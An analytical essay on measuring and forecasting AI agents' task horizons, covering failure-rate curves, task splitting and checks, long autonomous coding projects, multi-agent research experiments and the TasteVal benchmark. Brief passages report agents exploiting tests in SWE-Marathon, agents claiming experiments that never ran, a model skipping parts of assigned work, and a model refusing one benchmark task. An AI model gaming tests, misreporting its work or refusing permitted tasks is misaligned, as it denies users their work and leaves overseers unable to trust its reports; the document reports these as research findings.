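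If failure rates do fall as a task goes on, splitting a project without checking the pieces lowers the chance of success, because each new piece puts the agent back in the early stretch, where failure is most likely. With k at 0.6 and a horizon of 25 hours, an agent would finish the 160-hour project in one go 12% of the time, but would get all twenty separate pieces right only 0.1% of the time.

But a curve drawn across many different tasks can't show how the failure rate changes during a single task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that if the 80% horizon on a METR-style curve is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within tasks. Claude Mythos Preview's ratio is 0.18, so its curve doesn't show which of these patterns holds.

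The ambiguity arises because some tasks are harder per hour than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 5 hours on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the rest, and its failure rate never changes during a task. It succeeds at 59% of 10-hour tasks and 38% of 40-hour tasks. Extrapolating from the 10-hour result at a single constant failure rate would give only 12% at 40 hours. The agent does better than that because nearly all the 40-hour tasks it completes are of the easier kind, but someone who assumed all tasks were equally hard per hour might conclude that its failure rate falls during a task.

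Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence that failure rates fall over the course of a task. For several leading models, they appeared to rise. However, in the newer of METR's two data sets, the apparent rise disappears if the analysis keeps only tasks with measured human times. The finding also depends on the assumption that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps would be on their own.

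Zhao tested this last assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which a 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop between 48 and 96 steps. Much of the difficulty came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave Qwen the correct midpoint and set the second half as a new task, its error rate returned to about that of the short task.

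So splitting a task can help by itself, which Ord's model rules out. The evidence comes from small models on a toy problem, and the benefit depends on a midpoint known to be correct. Without a check, the second agent would start from the first one's output, including any errors.

The dispute about the curve matters much less when checks are good. The table shows the 50% horizon an agent needs for an even chance of getting all twenty 8-hour pieces right.

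| Share of faulty pieces caught | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, with Claude Mythos Preview's slope (β = 0.80) | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 hours | 520 hours | 1,180 hours |
| 50% | 81 hours | 220 hours | 380 hours |
| 90% | 18 hours | 29 hours | 32 hours |
| 99% | 3.7 hours | 1.7 hours | 2.2 hours |

Without checks, each piece has to succeed 96.6% of the time, and the three curves give very different horizons for reaching that rate. With a check that catches 90% of failures, a 74% success rate per attempt is enough, and the three horizons are within a factor of two of each other. The bottom row is optimistic because an agent with a horizon that short would fail most of its attempts, and the check would have to reject nearly all of those failures.

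### Failures that retries repeat

The table is calculated as if every attempt were independent, but agents tend to fail at the same tasks repeatedly. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time. If each attempt depended only on the task's length and luck, the figure would have been about 60%. Ryan Greenblatt has also noted that most of the variation in success is between tasks.

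Other benchmarks show the same thing. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) examined five collections of repeated attempts, mostly at coding tasks. Only 22 to 41% of model-task pairs included both a success and a failure. More attempts would have produced more mixed results, but the two collections with ten attempts per task still had only 35% and 41%.

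Checks and retries can't help with pieces the agent can never complete. Suppose 10% of pieces are beyond the agent and it completes each of the others eight times out of nine, for an average success rate of 80%. Even with a perfect check and unlimited retries, it would get all twenty pieces right only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). To have a 50% chance of getting all twenty right, no more than about 3.4% of pieces can be beyond it.

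A check still helps in this case, because repeated rejections show which pieces the agent can't do. On average the agent would fail on two in twenty, and the company could split those differently, give them to another model, or have a person do them. That may be enough for an automated coder, since the company could depend far more on its AI than on its engineers. It would not be full research automation, because the project would stop if nobody were there to do the two remaining pieces.

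Companies might save effort by spotting failing attempts early. Published monitors for this often score 0.85 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues showed that such scores can come almost entirely from recognising hard tasks. In their example, an agent attempts two software issues ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only each issue's failure rate, without looking at the attempts, scores 0.90 across all twenty attempts but does no better than chance within either issue.

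Early monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 when they compared attempts by the same model at the same task. Stopping attempts early began to help at scores of around 0.84 to 0.93. For now, predicting which pieces will cause trouble seems much easier than telling which attempt at a piece is going wrong.

### Why long tasks are hard for models

How well a chain works also depends on why agents fail at long tasks. One possible reason is random mistakes, since a longer task has more steps where an agent can make one. But random mistakes can't be the only reason, because a model's horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work.

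| Why the agent fails | What splitting does | What checks and retries do |
|---|---|---|
| Every step carries a small random risk | Nothing by itself | Help a great deal |
| Earlier mistakes or a crowded context make later steps worse | Helps, if each piece starts from a correct state | Stop a mistake from spreading |
| Some part of the task needs knowledge the model lacks | Isolates that part | Show where help is needed, but retries fail again |
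| The goal is vague and calls for judgment | Moves the judgment to whoever writes the plan | Help little, because tests can't settle what is good |
| The agent manages time badly or persists with a failing approach | Moves the problem to whoever sets the budgets | Catch missing results, but not poor priorities |

There is good evidence that one mistake leads to more. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), human annotators marked where agents went wrong in 2,518 runs. In software engineering, agents got 3% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5% and 58%. Some of this difference must come from hard tasks, where wrong steps are common anyway, but a more than tenfold increase is hard to explain by difficulty alone.

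How far a mistake spreads depends on the task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured success over increasingly long tasks in 10,664 runs. Even for the largest models tested, success fell fastest on a cipher task in which one misapplied edit spoils every later step. Task structure mattered almost as much as model ability.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues from 23,392 runs that reliability decays faster than it would if errors were independent. One model, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks. With independent errors, it would have completed 33% of tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22%. The average across the ten models tested, however, fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, while independent errors would give 34%. Averaging over unlike models inflates the 50.5% somewhat, but reliability evidently doesn't decay this fast in every model.

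Coding agents seem to fail more often because they don't use available information than because they lack knowledge. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by agents built on seven models, mostly from 2025. In 58% of the runs, the agent had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error, or could easily have got it. Most often, it acted on an assumption it hadn't checked. In 33%, it lacked the necessary knowledge or skill, and in the rest, something in the environment blocked it.

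In the same runs, about a quarter of the failed agents kept repairing the wrong problem after they could no longer succeed, and these repairs made up 39% of all wasted steps. Agents that recovered usually did so within about five steps. The first version of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) attributed the growth of horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

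Chains can be very long when errors are random and attempts at each step are easy to compare. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system of language models solved a 20-disk version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes more than a million moves. The system chose each move by a vote among several model calls. Without voting, it would have needed an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves to have even a 50% chance of a perfect run.

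Voting worked because the calls rarely agreed on the same wrong move. If a model consistently gets a step wrong, the wrong move wins the vote. The puzzle also has a known rule for choosing each move, so the system never had to revise its plan based on new information.

### Where errors enter and what catches them

Errors tend to occur early and go unnoticed. In the runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the median decisive error came at step 7 of a 27-step run. The first visible sign of it typically appeared around step 16, when most of these runs could no longer be recovered. In one case, an agent's command to enter a project folder failed silently. The agent treated the lack of an error message as success and built a whole website in the wrong place. The mistake became apparent 21 steps later, when the agent tried to save its work to the project.

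Of the successful agents, 71% also made at least one error and recovered, so making errors does not distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Both groups received error signals about equally often, but the successful agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of cases, compared with 37% for the failed ones.

Feedback from the environment seems to matter more than an agent's ability to notice its own mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests exposed what the agents had missed. In computer-use tasks, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19%. They had no comparable feedback on whether a fix had worked.

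Models are much worse at checking work when they have only a record of the run. The strongest of six leading models identified the first mistake in 27% of the software runs and 32% of the computer-use runs. When Zhao and colleagues had a model watch unfinished runs, it detected 18% of those that could no longer succeed, and 29% when it also knew the task's requirements. In the twenty-piece example, a check that caught 29% of faulty pieces would raise the chance of success only from 1% to about 4%. The comparison is loose, because a finished piece is easier to judge than a run in progress, but these monitors are far from the 90% detection rate in the example.

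Training can improve this. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on their annotations and used it to pick the best of several attempts at each task. This raised the success rate on the computer-use benchmark from 81.8% to 90.2%, eliminating almost half of the failures. It also eliminated about 10% of failures on software issues and about 6% on biological data analysis. Picking the best attempt can't help when every attempt has failed, so these figures understate how many faulty attempts Scout detected.

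Even a perfect check of each piece would miss errors in the plan or in how the pieces fit together. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to trace 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to where the error began. Most of the runs also had human labels, and Claude's starting point was within one step of the human label in 59% of those. The median error began 18% of the way through the run. In ten runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or altered version of the task, so the team could do every piece correctly and still answer the wrong question.

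In 72% of these failed runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the faulty belief or plan. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, and the same problem came back in another form.

For the same reason, going back and trying again often wouldn't have worked. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so a restart would have repeated it. They judged that an independent reviewer who read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught 74% of the failures, and that a fixed statement of the task and its limits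 could have caught 67%. Nobody has rerun the tasks with these safeguards, so both percentages are estimates.

Errors of this kind multiply the chance of failure for the whole project. If the plan is sound with probability r, the project succeeds with probability

$$P = r\,s^{20}$$

With r at 0.7, the 95% chance from the earlier example drops to 67%, and better checks on individual pieces cannot raise it above 70%. The pieces also have to match. If each of the nineteen handovers between consecutive pieces has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 68%. Running the combined system after each new piece would expose many of these mismatches early. A bad plan is harder to expose this way, because every piece may work exactly as planned.

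## Tests of agents on projects that would take people months

Since early 2026, several groups have given agents jobs that would take people weeks, months or years, and let them work with little or no help. Most of these jobs were software projects with good automatic checks, where agents are most likely to succeed at a long job by doing it as a series of short tasks. Agents got much further on these projects than their benchmark time horizons implied. They did less well on research, even in very large numbers.

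### Greenblatt's runs

Ryan Greenblatt wrote a scaffold in which some agents direct others, and ran it on publicly available models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Writing for Redwood Research, he describes two unnamed software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 work-years. He spent one to two hours writing guidance on goals, metrics and infrastructure, and reused much of it for other tasks. During the runs he reminded the agents which metrics mattered, nudged them to keep going, and repeated the instruction to clean up their code.

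He estimated that the agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work. On one project, they had nearly beaten, or had already beaten, a large closed-source program in some respects, but their version had bugs and lacked some features. On the other, he expected the result to be impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind. The code quality was low. He repeated the runs with different prompts and settings and got surprisingly similar results.

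This much labour doesn't establish a horizon of several months. The agents did somewhere between 1% of the work (three months out of 30 years) and a third of it (one year out of three), so METR's pass-or-fail scoring might count both projects as failures. Three months of useful work could also be a hundred separate improvements of five hours each, which would be five-hour tasks under Kwa's rule that only serial labour counts.

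The same setup made much less progress on an AI research task, which was to improve something that people had already optimized well. The agents made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They were poor at finding ideas, choosing which ones to investigate, and deciding how much effort each deserved. They spent most of their time on small adjustments, and a lot of it waiting for runs to finish. Results were easy to check on this task too, so a lack of checks can't explain why the agents made 10 to 80 times less progress than on the software. A lack of good ideas probably explains much of the difference, though this was a single, deliberately hard task.

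Greenblatt also tried to automate small safety-research projects. Agents completed chunks of fairly straightforward projects that would take a person without AI between a day and a few weeks. Opus 4.5 at first skipped large parts of the work, but he mostly fixed this with better prompts and scaffolding. The biggest remaining obstacle was the agents' poor judgment. He often made up for it by having them do a project far more thoroughly than a person would, including a lot of low-value work. This is affordable when an extra experiment costs a few dollars, but not when it needs hundreds of chips for a week.

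He expects that a person could help the agents a great deal with 15 minutes of tips each day. Agents lose sight of the bigger picture and make mistakes that are obvious even to someone who barely knows the project. But he found that the agents weren't very good at using advice.

### Twenty times longer at 50%, far shorter at 90%

Greenblatt based his estimate of a 20-fold gap between 50% horizons on METR's suite and on easy-to-verify software tasks that need no new ideas on these runs and others he had seen. He thought a ratio well above 100 was plausible. For the estimate, he assumed that the agent could spend about as much on computing as it would cost to have a person do the same work.

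The ratio is uncertain partly because the benchmark horizon is uncertain. The ratio implies 240 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 45 times the bottom of METR's interval for that model but less than 4 times the top.

Greenblatt thinks most of the gap comes from the tasks rather than from METR's agents having worse scaffolds, though better scaffolds might help moderately on METR's suite. Ajeya Cotra also points to the tasks. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she writes that METR's tasks are not very precisely specified, while agents already seemed to have horizons above 100 hours on certain extremely well-specified tasks.

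When work is easy to check, an agent can repair its own work, and a company can also train models on large numbers of similar tasks. *ProgramGym* (2026), for example, generates training environments in which agents must rebuild a program from its documentation and observed behaviour, with tests to score the result. Models may therefore improve faster at this kind of work than at research, where reliable scores are harder to produce.

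Greenblatt's estimates for high reliability are far lower. He expected that by the end of 2026, 50% horizons on these software tasks would be years to decades, but 90% horizons would be more like hours or days. Suppose the 50% horizon is five work-years (10,000 hours) and the 90% horizon is three working days (24 hours). Success at 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so the slope of the success curve is

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 9}{\ln(10{,}000/24)} \approx 0.36$$

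On this slope, making a task ten times longer divides the odds of success by only 2.3, compared with 6.3 on Claude Mythos Preview's slope. Length would then be a weak predictor of whether an agent will succeed. Success depends more on whether the task contains something the agent can't do, which fits Greenblatt's view that most of the variation is between tasks. A company with a list of such jobs should expect agents to finish some that take people a year and to fail repeatedly at others that take a week.

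### A C compiler written in two thousand sessions

The best-documented of the large software projects is a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one from scratch in two weeks, without internet access, for just under $20,000. It has 100,000 lines, passes 99% of most compiler test suites, and can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor. Carlini does not estimate how long the work would take a person, but Cotra lists the compiler among projects that would take a person many weeks or months.

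The agents worked without a manager agent. Each one claimed a job by writing a small file, did the job, and merged its changes with the other agents'. Then a new session started with no memory of the last one and had to work out the state of the project from the files and progress notes. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions. If one person would have needed a work-year (2,000 hours) to write the compiler, the average session did the equivalent of about one hour of human work, or about five hours if the compiler would have taken five work-years.

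Most of Carlini's own effort went into tests and feedback. He writes that the tests must be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem. When new features began to break old ones, he added automatic checks to block such changes.

Until the agents reached the Linux kernel, each could work on a different failing test or compile a different small program. Building the kernel was one giant job, so all sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes, making no more progress than one agent would have. To divide the work again, Carlini had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files and Claude's compiler do the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault was somewhere in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and each agent could look for bugs in a different set of files. This was possible because a person thought of the method and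 a correct compiler already existed. A research team looking for an unknown effect has no such reference to check its results against.

The compiler produces less efficient code with all its optimizations turned on than GCC does with all its own turned off. It builds many programs but not all, so it can't yet replace an ordinary compiler. Its assembler and linker, which produce the final runnable program, were still buggy. It also relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own code for that step exceeded 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32.

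Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but only partly succeeded, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that already worked. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of the model's abilities. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to a summary by Willison (2026). Lattner thought that AI automates implementation, which makes design more important.

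### Rebuilding existing programs

METR and Epoch AI turned this kind of project into a benchmark. Rein (2026), in *MirrorCode*, announced the first results in April as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* covers 25 existing programs. For each one, a single agent must write its own version without human help. The agent can run the original program and read its documentation, but can't see its source code or use the internet. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, and about a third of the tests are hidden from the agent.

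Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The benchmark's makers believe a person without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. That is 80 to 680 hours of work, so the run cost between 37 cents and about three dollars per human hour replaced. The best versions failed one of 2,001 tests, so they didn't solve the task under the benchmark's strict rule, though Epoch AI considers them nearly perfect. An agent worked on one of the largest programs for 19 days, which cost $2,600.

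When the full benchmark came out in June, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The models had probably seen many of the original programs in training. But Epoch AI doubts that memory explains most of the results, because the models succeeded on some programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on some they did seem to remember. Another limit, which is harder to remove, is that the agent never has to decide what would be worth building, because the original program defines everything the new one should do.

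Other tests of very long software projects gave less impressive results. ProgramBench also asks agents to rebuild programs, and AI Beat (2026) reported in May that no model had fully rebuilt any of them and that the agents' code was structured differently from people's. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported in June that the leading agents solved fewer than 30% of 20 long tasks. In 13.8% of the attempts, agents tried to exploit the test or its environment instead of doing the work.

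Tests also seem to become weaker checks as a program grows. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) let agents see tests of single features, then scored them on hidden tests that combined those features. The gap between the visible and hidden test scores grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. At that rate, going from 1,000 lines to 100,000 would add 56 points. This is a problem for long chains, because a check that catches 90% of faulty pieces in a small project may catch far fewer in a large one.

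Newer models still can't reliably keep a program sound as it grows. In SlopCodeBench, agents extend a program in stages, with a checkpoint after each. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met the core requirements at 69% of the checkpoints but the strict standard at only 16%.

### Research projects with many agents

Little is public about the largest projects inside the leading companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The compiler would take a person much longer.

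*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a project with many more agents. Its ten thousand agents were told only to improve the pretraining of language models. They competed for computing power by submitting proposals, which other parts of the system reviewed. A human "mayor" distributed resources but assigned no tasks. One lab in this society reported a way to reach the same quality with about 30% less compute. The saving would be valuable if it holds up, but the labs that tested it don't yet agree on whether it does.

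A second experiment had 936 agents in 35 laboratories produce 936 studies in twelve weeks. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that people chose the topics, hardware and budgets but were not supposed to write or debug code. Most experiments used small language models, so the agents could check results by running the code. Nearly a third of the 62 agents in the first laboratory openly revised a claim before publishing their studies. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the research was rigorous but less novel than people's, and that the agents still needed human guidance. The output was about one study per agent, so the experiment tested many modest projects side by side rather than one project that lasted for months.

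Some research can be divided even further. In October, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* described a search through data from millions of brain cells, carried out with the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reports that the search used 1,946 agents and took 32 minutes, which is more than 1,000 agent-hours if they all ran the whole time. Each agent's share might take a person much longer than half an hour, but no single agent had to do the whole analysis. The search produced a list of leads that people still have to test in the laboratory.

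Agents did worst on open questions. Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026) summarizes a test in which nine agents worked on unsolved questions from US national laboratories. None of their 135 papers met all of the experts' requirements, 114 failed an integrity check, and several agents claimed to have run experiments that never took place. GPT-6 Astra did best. Agents have done better on research tasks with a defined goal. *Over eight months of progress in two* cites Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours.

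### Long horizons, or work that divides

The success on large software projects has two possible explanations. Agents may have horizons of months on such work, so that one agent can complete a whole project. Or the work may divide so well that a relay of people on short shifts could also finish it, in which case a decomposed horizon of a few days is enough.

The most direct test would be to have people rebuild gotree in one-week shifts, with a new person each week. If they succeeded about as often as the agents, the agents' result could be explained without long horizons. No one seems to have done this, and it would be expensive. Tests on the agents would be cheaper.

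| What to observe | If agents have horizons of months | If the work divides into pieces of days |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the agent's memory every few days but keep its files and notes | Results get clearly worse | Results hardly change |
| Compare tasks of equal human length, some with many separate faults and some with one tangled fault | Similar success on both | Much more success on separate faults |
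| Give the agent ordinary three-day tasks of the same kind | It almost always succeeds | It fails whenever a piece is too hard for it |
| Inspect how the finished program fits together | One consistent design | Duplicated parts, and repairs that break other parts |

The compiler project is close to an experiment on the first row, because every session began without any memory of the others, and the agents still produced a program that can build Linux. The trouble with the kernel also fits the right-hand column, since the agents got stuck when the job was in one piece and made progress once Carlini split it. The state of the code fits that column as well, because Carlini had to assign one agent to merge duplicate functions, and late repairs often broke something else.

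Greenblatt's estimates are relevant to the third row. An agent with a five-year horizon and a success curve as steep as Claude Mythos Preview's would complete 99% of three-day tasks. Greenblatt expected an agent with that horizon to complete only about 90% of tasks that take hours or days, even though it could complete half of those that take years. This is easier to understand if the long tasks are mostly collections of manageable pieces.

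The MirrorCode results look like better evidence for long horizons because a single agent did everything, including designing the overall structure, but even a 19-day run doesn't settle the question. A long run fills the model's context, and the scaffold then compresses the earlier record to make room. After several rounds of this, the agent works largely from its own files and summaries, much as a new member of a relay would.

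ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) offers more controlled comparisons, on tasks that take people 57 hours on average and up to 320. On 17 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 out of 100 when it worked for 12 hours without a break, and 36.1 when it made six separate two-hour attempts and kept the best. The agent therefore benefits from building on its earlier work, not just from having more chances to succeed. But each new attempt started without the earlier files or memory, so the comparison can't show whether files and notes alone would have been enough.

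A second comparison in *EdgeBench* is closer to the first row of the table. Opus 4.8 worked on 42 tasks with a context of either 200,000 or one million tokens (short chunks of text), and kept its files in both cases. The larger context raised its score by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after twelve. Seeing more of the earlier work clearly helps. But if longer projects depended more and more on remembering everything, this advantage should have grown over the run, whereas it shrank slightly. Twelve hours may be too short for the effect to appear.

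The evidence favours division as the main explanation for the large software projects, though it is weaker for the rebuilt programs than for the compiler. Running the relay with people would make the case much stronger, but nobody has done so.

The two explanations lead to different expectations for research that can't be divided into smaller tasks. If agents have a horizon of months, they should be able to spend months on a single tangled problem, such as finding out why the gain from the data-ordering project disappears in larger models, as long as they get reliable feedback. If the software projects succeeded because they could be divided, they are weak evidence about such a problem, and the research tasks that agents have attempted directly are better evidence. Greenblatt's agents made a few days' to just over a week's progress on the AI research task and did safety research in chunks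 of a day to a few weeks. Mythos Preview completed two tasks of more than 40 hours, and OpenAI's standard for its research intern was a few days. These tasks also differ from the software projects in how much they depend on ideas and judgment, so we can't attribute the shorter lengths to indivisibility alone.

The choice between the explanations shifts a forecast by about two years. Going from a horizon of one work-week to one work-year takes 5.6 doublings, or 25 months at 4.5 months per doubling. A forecaster who sees the compiler as proof of a one-year horizon, when agents can manage only a week of undivided research, would expect that research to be automated about 25 months too early.

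## What research needs besides long tasks

Task horizons are measured on tasks written by someone other than the AI. That person decided the task was worth doing, described what success looks like, and usually supplied a way to score it. Researchers do these things as part of their job. An AI might therefore be unable to automate research, no matter how long its horizon is on coding tasks.

The ability to complete easily checked software tasks of any length may not be enough to automate AI research. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in early 2026 that the length of such tasks AI could handle was already growing faster than exponentially, because an agent that keeps noticing and repairing its mistakes can keep working indefinitely. Such an agent could write any program that came with good tests and still be unable to decide which experiment to run next.

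Loosely specified software requires more judgment, for example to choose a design that will still make sense in two years. An AI with a horizon of years on that kind of work would presumably have some of what research needs. But Greenblatt thought that agents' judgment was improving substantially more slowly than their general abilities, probably because it comes mostly from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. He added that fast progress in pretraining during 2026 might close the gap.

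### Which laboratory work is easy to check

Greenblatt sorted the work of an AI company by whether an agent can check its own results with little effort and how much the work depends on new ideas. He concluded that not much of it is clearly easy in both respects.

| Work | Can an agent check it cheaply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a fast version of an experiment from an exact description | Yes | It can compare the results with a slow, correct version at small scale |
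| Building well-specified internal tools | Yes | Tests can cover what the tool should do |
| Trying out prompts and scaffolds | Yes, with a good benchmark | Each trial is cheap |
| Building training environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring) | Unclear | It is hard to tell whether an environment is sound, or how much harm a flawed one does |
| Collecting and processing data | Unclear | Presumably because bad data may show only in the trained model |
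| Optimizing a full-scale training run | No | Confirming the gain takes an expensive run |
| Choosing ideas, designing experiments and reading results | No | No test settles whether the choice was good |

Work in the top three rows can matter a great deal because fast implementations make complicated model designs practical and let a company combine different kinds of chips. But the same programming skill is harder to apply to a full-scale run. For example, a company can speed up training by letting some machines work from slightly outdated copies of the model. The model may then learn less well even if the code runs perfectly, and the company can measure how much less only with a large run.

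Other factors matter besides ease of checking. Some software, such as programs that coordinate many machines, is hard to build through a series of small repairs even when tests exist. OpenAI's agents also did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code to serve models, which one would not have predicted from the table.

### Why costly experiments favour choosing well

Checking and retrying makes unreliable agents useful when each check costs almost nothing. Suppose a share q of an agent's ideas work, each attempt costs a in agent time, and each test costs c. The average cost of one success is

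$$\frac{a+c}{q}$$

Suppose an agent costs $100 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten. If testing each idea costs $1, a success costs $1,010 on average. If the test is a week-long training run on 300 chips, it uses 50,400 chip-hours. At $2.50 per chip-hour, each run costs $126,000 and a success costs $1.26 million. Making the agent free would cut the cost of a success by 99% with the $1 test, but by less than 0.1% with the training run. Doubling the share of ideas that work would halve the cost in both cases. For a company with enough chips for only one training run at a time, it would also cut the average wait for a success from ten weeks to five.

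Companies reduce this cost by testing ideas on small models first, but a gain in a small model can disappear in larger ones, as it did in the data-ordering project. Small runs are also noisy. If a useless change has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, a hundred useless changes will produce about five false discoveries. Somebody has to decide which apparent gains deserve a large run, and fast agents make these decisions more frequent.

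It is also hard to train models to make these decisions. A company can't let a model practise on thousands of full-scale training runs, although Greenblatt thinks skill gained on cheaper experiments might carry over. He found Opus 4.5 a bit too reluctant to spend resources and Opus 4.6 a bit too willing, and he expected some of this to be easy to fix. But he thinks that using expensive resources more efficiently than the best human experts is equivalent to having research taste at least as good as theirs, and in early 2026 he thought this was at least several years away at the current rate of progress.

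### TasteVal: choosing the next experiment

By October, AI had surpassed experts at a small-scale version of this skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the choice of experiments separately from the programming. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. The first model then designs the next experiment. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

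The eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published an unused one that closely resembles the data-ordering project. The researcher selects and orders 500 million tokens from a pool of about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. A small model then trains on the selection, and the score depends on how well it predicts clean text it was not trained on.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid each to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two experts attempted each task with the same budget and the same programming model, but without AI help in designing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard for comparison.

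The main result is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed about 17 chip-hours to get as far as the expert did in 40. This result covers seven of the eight tasks, because Opus 5.5 refused the other one. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including wages.

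GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best models' multipliers doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. Their final scores after the full 40 hours, measured relative to the expert's, doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models are therefore reaching expert results much sooner, but their lead at the end of the 40 hours is growing slowly.

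Separating experiment design from programming doesn't seem to have held the models back. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it both designed and programmed the experiments, and 0.84 when it only designed them.

A clear score helps the models a lot. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and told the model only that somebody would score its submission. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. Four tasks are too few for either drop to be statistically significant, and the experts could see the score when they worked, so the lower figures understate how well the models compare with them. But researchers at AI companies often have to invent their own measure of progress, and a drop of about half suggests how much the models relied on being given one.

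The models succeeded without new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Most submissions from the less efficient runs were tuned versions of a known recipe, while those from the more efficient runs mostly combined known methods. None contained an invented component, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either. Of these, 72% combined known methods, 20% were tuned recipes and 8% modified an existing method. The result is therefore better evidence of what people and models can achieve in 40 chip-hours than of a gap between them.

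The best experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that. The models lacked this habit, and Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether its result would hold. Such checks matter more when a false discovery leads to a $126,000 run.

Models can also save computing power by thinking instead of running experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results. Models have closed half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by about October 2030. In a separate test, making Opus 5.0 think at length between experiments raised its multiplier by a factor of 1.38, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent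 with no improvement.

Greenblatt's estimate of at least several years was too long for small experiments with clear scores, but nobody has shown this for large experiments. The week-long training run in the earlier example uses 1,260 times as much chip time as an entire TasteVal attempt, so an expert or a model gets far fewer chances to learn from results.

### TASTE: judging what is worth testing

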